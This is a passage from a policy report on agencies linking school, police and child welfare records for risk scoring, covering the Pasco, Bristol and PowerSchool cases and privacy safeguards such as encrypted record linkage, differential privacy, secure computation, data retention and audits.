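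The Florida Auditor General has since reported that the portal's login controls need improvement. A second system, which went live in August 2025, stores completed threat assessments. Escambia County Public Schools' *Florida Safety and Threat Management Portal* says that a user's role on the school's team determines what they can see or edit. The law generally bars the state's own school safety office from access. But schools are now building a central file on pupils whom someone once thought might be dangerous, and other agencies could later ask for it.

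**Bristol.** A joint team from the city council and Avon and Somerset Police, based in a police station, created the Think Family Database. The team's leader, Gary Davies, was a former police chief superintendent. The database launched in 2016 and holds records on about 475,000 current and former residents, according to The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects*. *Think Family Database* (Davies, 2020) reported that by 2020 it had 600 users, including housing, benefits and police safeguarding staff, who ran around 5,000 searches a month. The council's current web page, *Insight Bristol*, lists only council staff as users of the full family view and says that about 130 schools will have an app with less detail.

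The team originally wanted to let social workers and other frontline staff see a family's whole situation. A police data scientist then led the development of models that scored children for their risk of sexual and criminal exploitation. Persistent absence from school or mental health problems raised a child's sexual exploitation score. The model also searched children's social connections for links to likely victims or perpetrators. Social workers used the scores to decide which children to help first, and police used them to look for potential predators. Those uses can be hard to separate when dealers have pressed a teenager into carrying drugs, because the teenager is both a victim and a possible suspect.

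Wilding and Burgess report in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted* that the police wanted one model for all five council areas they covered. Data agreements with the other councils stalled, so the police dropped Bristol's council data and used only police data. Bristol staff then complained that vulnerable children were missing from the results and that recent victims of sexual offenses scored below burglars.

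This was in effect an accidental test of removing the council's records, and it suggests that they had been improving the scores. The evidence is weak because it rests on staff impressions. Davies also said that even the earlier scores mostly gave workers information they already had. Independent reviewers from the nonprofit Social Finance could not test the models in 2023 because nobody could find the source code. The council judged both models "not fit for operational use" and stopped using them that year.

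Parents still find it hard to learn what the database holds. In March 2025, a man assaulted a 14-year-old boy outside the boy's school, according to the Bristol Cable's *Surveillance isn’t safeguarding* (2026). The boy's mother says police then referred him to social services because they suspected that a gang was recruiting him. When she asked the council for his records, it wanted him to send his consent from his school email account. She eventually received some information about the incident, but nothing about what the database held on him. The exploitation models had closed almost two years before the assault, so a current score can't explain the referral. Officers may have had other grounds, but his mother has no way to check.

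### What made police use more likely

In Pasco, it probably mattered most that deputies already had access to the records. They could search school records without permission, so principals had no chance to question a search. Police also had access to the state's child welfare database for abuse investigations and missing children cases, and the sheriff's office used that access for another purpose, writing in its manual, "Fortunately, these records are available to us."

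Under the contract that Student Privacy Compass examined, school deputies were to identify pupils "in need of services", which could mean a child who needs a tutor or one whom police want to watch. This vague purpose made it hard to say that anyone had broken the agreement. Florida's portal has a narrower purpose, so a search made without a reported threat would be easier to recognize as misuse.

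Stationing officers in schools gave the sheriff a reason to have the data and people to act on it. Police can have a role without officers in schools, however. In Bristol they gained theirs by building the models. Avon and Somerset Police's *Data science* says that the council shared data and the police sent exploitation models back. The same page says that an ethics group reviews every product, but a police spokesperson told Wilding and Burgess that the group had never met, because no model had raised potential ethical issues.

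Secrecy let these uses continue. The Saint Paul plan collapsed within weeks of the mayor and superintendent publicly opposing it, while Pasco's program ran for nine years before reporters explained it. These cases are known because they caused scandals, so they can't be used to estimate how often police reuse such records. Experts told Lieberman in 2020 that they had seen no evidence of Pasco's practices on a larger scale nationwide.

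### Whether anyone became safer

None of the four cases has shown a measured safety benefit. The Pasco sheriff credited the wider policing program with a fall in burglaries, larcenies and car thefts, but Ellenbogen and McGrory point out that nearby police areas saw similar declines. Student Privacy Compass wrote that the sheriff's office had refused to provide any real evidence that the pupil program worked. The Saint Paul partners never shared any data. Florida's auditors examined who could log in to the state's systems, not whether the portal had prevented any violence.

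Bristol has the best case that linking records helps. The Social Finance review found that the database saved staff time and could lead to "timelier responses", although it called the risk scores the project's "weakest element". This supports giving social workers a quick view of a family's history, but not scoring children or sharing the scores with police. The council has also said that the schools app helped protect hundreds of children, according to The Bristol Cable's *Police and council defend safeguarding app*. Teachers might have spotted many of those children without it. The council piloted the app in four schools before offering it more widely, so it could have compared what happened to pupils in schools with and without it. The result it has reported so far is "overwhelmingly positive" feedback from schools.

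## Ways to limit what is linked, seen and kept

The first safeguard is a rule about when an agency should link records, because nobody can misuse a link that was never made. Other safeguards limit who can read the linked records, how long agencies keep them, and what happens when a tool fails.

### A gain set in advance

Under a necessity test, an agency links a new source only if an ablation test shows that the source improves the model for one particular decision by at least the amount the agency set beforehand. Setting the amount first matters because a developer who has spent months obtaining jail records will be tempted to call any improvement worthwhile.

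Suppose a hotline receives 10,000 referrals a year and flags 1,000. The agency decides to use jail records only if they help the model correctly flag at least 20 more children a year who later enter care. In a test on one year of referrals, the model with jail records flags 60 such children that the old model missed, but misses 40 that the old model flagged. The net gain is 20, with a standard error of about √(60 + 40) = 10, so the true gain could be anywhere from 0 to 40. Three years of similar referrals would narrow the range to between 9 and 31 a year. The agency should therefore also decide in advance how certain it needs to be that the gain meets its minimum.

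Passing the test for a hotline would not justify using the records to score newborns or match foster families.

The closest working example is the precision standard that What Works for Children's Social Care set before testing its models in England. But it applied to whole models, not to each source of data, and none of the models met it.

Even to test whether linking the records helps, someone must first link them. An agency can limit the intrusion by using a de-identified sample of past cases and deleting it if the source fails the test. Someone must also decide whether 20 children justify 10,000 searches, which an accuracy test cannot determine.

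### Separating names from histories

For the trial linkage, an agency can divide the work so that nobody handles both names and life histories. Christen, Schnell and Vidanage (2025), in *Information Leakage in Data Linkage*, describe the usual procedure, which for a school district and a court would go like this:

1. Each sends a separate matching team its names, birth dates and arbitrary row numbers, but no suspensions or charges.
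2. The matching team finds the pairs and sends both organizations a new code for each one.
3. The school district attaches the codes to its suspensions and the court to its charges. They remove the names and send the results to a third team.
4. That team joins the rows that share a code and gives the combined file to the analysts.

The linkages in South London and South Australia also kept names from most analysts. In step 2, however, the school district still learns which of its pupils appear in the other database. If that database lists families reported for abuse, this is the information that needed protecting. The matching team could instead send the pairs straight to the third team, but the third team would then need everyone's history, including that of pupils who matched nobody.

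The matching staff also know which databases the names came from, and a name's presence in a jail database is revealing by itself. Christen and colleagues warn that even trained, trusted employees can be curious about neighbors, relatives or former lovers. Two employees can undo the separation by comparing what they hold.

### Turning a name into a string of bits

The matching team can link records without seeing readable names. One way is to scramble each name with a secret key and compare the resulting codes, but ordinary scrambling turns "Smith" and "Smyth" into completely different codes, so one typing error prevents a match.

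Schnell, Bachteler and Reiher (2009), in *Privacy-preserving record linkage using Bloom filters*, proposed a code that keeps similar names similar. Software splits each name into overlapping pairs of characters, with a blank at each end:

- SMITH: _S, SM, MI, IT, TH, H_
- SMYTH: _S, SM, MY, YT, TH, H_

It then starts with a row of zeros, 30 of them in this example, numbered 0 to 29. Two scrambling formulas turn each pair of characters into two positions, and the software changes the zeros there to ones. The pair _S sets positions 1 and 5, and IT sets 27 and 29. After those two pairs, the code for SMITH is

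01000 10000 00000 00000 00000 00101

Once the software has added every pair, SMITH has 11 ones and SMYTH has 10, and 8 of them are in the same positions. A standard measure of similarity is twice the number shared divided by the total:

(2 × 8)/(11 + 10) = 0.76

The same measure applied to the letter pairs gives (2 × 4)/(6 + 6) = 0.67. The coded names look slightly more alike because different pairs sometimes set the same position. In tests on simulated data, Schnell and colleagues found that 1,000-bit codes gave about as good matches as readable names.

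The method spread widely. According to *Breaking BAD?* (Armknecht and Schäfer, 2026), one project in Brazil used it to link the records of about 114 million people.

### How attackers recover the names

These codes are vulnerable because of the same property that makes them useful. Common names produce common patterns, so an attacker can look for repeated groups of 1s and work out which letter pairs they stand for. Kroll and Steinmetzer automated this attack in *Automated Cryptanalysis of Bloom Filter Encryptions of Health Records* (2014), rebuilding the names by comparing the recovered letter pairs with lists of common names. Their attack worked even when one code combined several identifiers.

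A newer attack uses similarities between whole names instead of individual letters. The attacker obtains an ordinary list of names that overlaps with the coded database, perhaps a voter roll, and maps which names resemble one another. The attacker then maps the codes in the same way and aligns the two maps. Armknecht and Schäfer report that such attacks had defeated every standard code of this type except one, which added a further round of scrambling. They then broke that one too, identifying up to 91.6% of the records in a simulated database.

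They also propose a replacement that resists all the known attacks. It may be secure, but the field's record is poor, and other researchers broke one earlier alternative within a year of its publication.

Using a different key for each subgroup, such as each birth year, makes attacks much less successful, according to *Developing realistic attack models for privacy preserving record linkage*, DFG's summary of a German research project. But a record with the wrong birth year can then no longer match, and many errors in birth dates turned up in the South London linkage.

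Encrypted matching is still worth using, since an attacker needs skill and a suitable list of names to undo it, while anyone can read a plain spreadsheet. But it protects only the names and other identifiers used for matching, so analysts receive the records of suspensions, jail stays and placements in readable form.

### One pupil in 40,000

A life history can identify someone even without a name. If a research file covers 40,000 pupils in a county, a neighbor who remembers three things about the boy across the street might be able to pick out his record.

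| What the neighbor knows | Pupils who still fit |
| --- | --- |
| He is in the file | 40,000 |
| He went to Oak Street Middle School | 600 |
| The school suspended him on March 12 | 4 |
| He entered foster care in April | 1 |

The neighbor can now read the rest of the row, which might include the father's jail bookings and the mother's addiction treatment. Linking another source makes the file more useful to a model, but it also adds dates that make people easier to single out.

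In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, identified the Massachusetts governor's record in a hospital file without names by comparing birth date, sex and postal code with a voter list.

An agency can make the details less precise by replacing the date with a school year and the school with a district, so that perhaps 25 pupils fit the description. But the model would lose the timing it needs to detect a sudden change, and if all 25 had a parent in jail, the neighbor would still learn that about the boy. Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Responsible Data Sharing Capacity throughout Government*, consider widely used anonymization methods inadequate and recommend newer ones, including differential privacy and secure joint computation.

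### Training with noise

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one family from the finished model. A training method has this property if, for every possible result,

P(result with the family's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.1, including the family can make any result at most about 10% more likely. At ε = 1, it can make a result 2.7 times as likely.

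In practice, software trains the model in many small steps. At each step it caps how far one family's records can move the weights, then adds random noise. The cap has to cover all of a family's records together. If the developer protects each referral separately at ε = 1, a family with five referrals gets only the weaker protection of ε = 5, which lets its records change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to 148.

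The noise added for differential privacy makes estimates less accurate, especially for small groups, which in child welfare are often the groups that most need reliable estimates. It could easily cancel a gain of 0.02 in AUC. The best-known use of differential privacy is in the published tables of the 2020 US census, which were meant to describe populations rather than score families.

Differential privacy cannot hide a family from the hotline worker who sees its score. Suppose an agency made the flag private at ε = 1. The chance of each result, flag or no flag, could then differ by a factor of at most 2.7 between any two families. If the most dangerous household had a 90% chance of a flag, and so a 10% chance of none, the safest could have at most a 27% chance of none. The agency would therefore flag even the safest household at least 73% of the time, which would make the flag nearly worthless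 to the worker.

### Computing on records nobody can read

Secure joint computation lets agencies calculate a joint result without showing each other their records. In one version, each agency splits its number into two random-looking parts and sends each part to a separate server. For example, a child's school record might add 3 points to a score and a parent's jail record might add 5, with the servers keeping only the last two digits of any sum.

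| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Real value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School points | 71 | 32 | 3 |
| Jail points | 48 | 57 | 5 |
| Sum | 19 | 89 | 8 |

Neither server can work out any of the real values alone, but adding their sums gives 19 + 89 = 108, or 8 after dropping the first digit.

Allegheny County tried this kind of method on more than 2 million records from five datasets, including child welfare, jail and mental health records. One query calculated the share of parents in child welfare cases who had received publicly funded mental health care. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Privacy-Preserved Data Sharing for Evidence-Based Policy Decisions* reports that the answers were consistent with those from ordinary analysis. But with nearly 200,000 records, the software took almost three hours. A second method, which decrypts the records only inside a sealed-off part of a processor, took a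 tenth of a second, but the county would have to trust the chip's maker.

Erin Dalton, a county official, said in Route Fifty's *Mining government data while protecting privacy* (2019) that the technology held great promise for jobs that could run overnight but "might have a way to go" for quick decisions. The trial calculated a few percentages, so it doesn't show how long training a risk model would take.

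Again, the protection ends when someone reads the score. A screener who sees a score of 8 and knows that the child's school record added 3 points can work out that the parent's jail record added the other 5. The screener also needs the family's name and address to act on the score.

### The PowerSchool theft

These methods concern people who are supposed to have some access to the data. Pooled records also attract people who aren't.

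PowerSchool, a US company, sells software that schools use to store pupils' personal, medical, attendance and academic records. In December 2024 a hacker used a contractor's stolen login to enter the company's support portal. Each school system had its own database, but the hacker could reach thousands of them with that login, and opened databases from there. The portal did not require a second form of identification, such as a code sent to a phone. Alberta OIPC's *Investigation into the PowerSchool Breach* (2025), by the Canadian province's privacy regulator, also criticizes a remote access feature that was always on.

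Smalley's *Texas sues PowerSchool for breach exposing the data of students and teachers* reports that the theft affected about 6,500 of PowerSchool's 18,000 customers and exposed data on 62.4 million students and 9.5 million teachers. Bloomberg Law's *Movate Stuck With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach* (2026) puts the total lower, at nearly 50 million people in 4,700 districts.

The stolen data varied by district and included names, birth dates, home addresses, some Social Security numbers, medical notes, disability and special education records, custody arrangements and bus stops. For a child living at an address hidden from a violent parent, the custody and bus stop details could be more dangerous than a stolen Social Security number. PowerSchool told the Alberta regulator that the hacker copied only the student and teacher tables, so attendance histories were probably not stolen.

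PowerSchool paid a ransom to have the data deleted. The attackers kept it and began extorting school districts in the United States and Canada, SecurityWeek reported. Matthew Lane, a Massachusetts college student, pleaded guilty, and in October 2025 a judge sentenced him to four years in prison and ordered him to pay about $14.1 million in restitution (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, *Worcester College Student Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Cyber Extortions*, 2025).

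Texas sued PowerSchool in 2025. In March 2026 a federal judge in California let parts of the lawsuits by families and school districts against PowerSchool and its owner, Bain Capital, go ahead (Bloomberg Law, *Bain Struggles to Dismiss PowerSchool User Data Breach Claims*, 2026). The litigation was still pending in November, when the privacy campaigner Leonie Haimson reported that New York City had just extended a contract with PowerSchool for tracking teachers' absences (*In which NYC Department of Education proves once again...*, 2026). North Carolina, by contrast, had dropped the company.

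A county warehouse would hold data on far fewer people than PowerSchool did, but a thief could learn much more about each of them. The stolen data could include a child's history of abuse, which can't be replaced after a theft the way a school ID number can.

### Expiry dates

Many of the victims had left school long before the breach. In Newfoundland and Labrador, the stolen student records went back to 1995 and included 244,917 health plan numbers that the education department had no authority to collect or keep. The regulator told the department to delete them (Newfoundland and Labrador OIPC, *Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner releases Report P-2026-001*, 2026). In Toronto, records from as far back as 1985 may have been exposed (CTV News, *PowerSchool data breach*).

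An expiry rule would have kept many of those people's records from being stolen. Alberta's requires schools to keep a student's record for seven years after the student leaves. But a school board can vote to keep records longer, and an expired record disappears only if somebody deletes every copy.

An agency can work out how long it needs to keep the data for a risk model. If the model's predictors go back three years, scoring a new call requires three years of records. If the outcome takes two years to observe, training on four years of past referrals requires nine years of records, because the newest usable referral is two years old, the oldest is six, and its predictors go back another three. The agency could keep names on the latest three years of records and store the rest without them.

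Under a strict three-year cut-off, a jail stay counts fully after 35 months and not at all after 37. A developer can instead reduce a record's weight gradually, for example by halving it every year. A 60-day stay would then count as 30 days after one year and under 4 after four years. But this changes only the score. The old record remains in the file, where a thief or a curious employee could find it.

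### Sealed records and models already trained

When a court seals a parent's juvenile case, deleting the case from the data warehouse may not be enough. The software may already have used it to label the parent "ever on probation" and stored that label separately. The agency has to delete the label too and recalculate any score still in use.

The sealed case may also have helped set the model's weights. Version 2 of Allegheny's tool has 126 weights fitted to 45,801 records, so one case would barely change any of them, and nobody could realistically reconstruct it from the weights. More complex models can preserve traces of unusual cases. The simplest remedy is to retrain regularly, say once a year, after removing everything that courts have sealed since the last training. For models that take a long time to train, researchers have developed a method that divides the data into parts and trains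 a separate model on each, so that deleting a record requires retraining only one of them.

Regulators can also order a company to discard a model. In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy any algorithms it had built from data collected illegally from children. This is a much stronger remedy than deleting only the data, which lets the company keep the model it built from them.

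### Logs, access and correction

An access log records who opened which file and when. It can deter an employee from looking up an ex-partner and, if it is kept long enough, help investigators trace a leak. Someone used the stolen PowerSchool login in August and September 2024, but the logs of the student databases didn't go back far enough to show whether that person took anything. Logs are also less useful when a login is stolen, because the hacker's activity appears under a real support worker's account. An agency can set alerts for when an account opens an unusual number of files, such as thousands overnight.

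Estonia lets residents check online which public bodies have looked up their data in participating databases. In child protection, such a service would need delays or exceptions, because an abusive parent could learn from it that an investigation had started.

Letting parents see the file matters as much as letting them see the log, because they are the people most likely to notice a stranger's arrest recorded there by mistake. FERPA lets US parents inspect their child's education records and ask the school to correct them. Credit scoring rules offer an example of how to disclose and correct the risk score itself. A US lender that rejects someone because of a credit score must disclose the score and the main factors behind it. The applicant can dispute errors, which the credit bureau must usually investigate within 30 days.

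A correction that takes thirty days comes too late to prevent an investigation that begins the day after a hotline call, so it mostly protects a family from the same error the next time it is scored. The agency would also have to withhold some details, such as the caller's identity. A right to correct errors doesn't help when a student was in fact suspended but another school would never have suspended them.

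### Outside audit

Outsiders can audit a model when they have its training data and weights, as the ACLU did with Allegheny's tool. Bristol's reviewers could not test the exploitation models because the source code was missing. An agency that wants a meaningful audit therefore has to archive each version of its model, the data behind it and the scores it produced.

An audit can also miss the weak point. PowerSchool gave the Alberta regulator an outside examiner's report on its security controls for the year to June 2024, and the results of a test that month in which outsiders tried to break into its software. Six months later, the hacker got in through the support portal, which PowerSchool had not classed as critical for its security assessments.

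The Alberta school bodies had relied on contracts in which PowerSchool promised adequate protection. The regulator ruled that the school bodies remained responsible and should have checked that PowerSchool was keeping its promises. Ontario's regulator found that some boards had also collected too much sensitive information and kept it far longer than necessary, according to CP24's *GTA school boards did not have reasonable measures to stave off student data breach* (2025).

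### Closing a tool

Agencies have shut down child welfare models, usually after bad results or bad publicity. Illinois dropped one in 2017 after it rated thousands of children as extremely likely to die or be seriously injured but missed some who did die. Oregon stopped using its hotline tool in 2022, shortly after news reports about racial disparities in Allegheny County's tool.

A rule written at launch for when to stop using the tool would make that decision less dependent on a scandal. The agency could commit to suspending the score if precision at its cut-off stayed below a stated level for six months, or if an audit was more than a year late. It would also need to name the procedure screeners should return to, because a county whose staff no longer know how to work without the tool will find reasons to keep it.

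The rule should cover the data as well as the software. In March 2021, one Alberta school division gave PowerSchool notice that it would end its contract that August. In July 2022, the division's staff noticed that its database was still online and asked PowerSchool to remove it. Two weeks later, PowerSchool replied that it had taken the database down. In January 2025, after the theft, staff found that they could still open it. The hacker had taken the data of the division's pupils, parents and staff more than three years after the division left PowerSchool. PowerSchool then shut the database down, but when Alberta OIPC published its findings that November, the regulator still could not establish whether the company had deleted the data.
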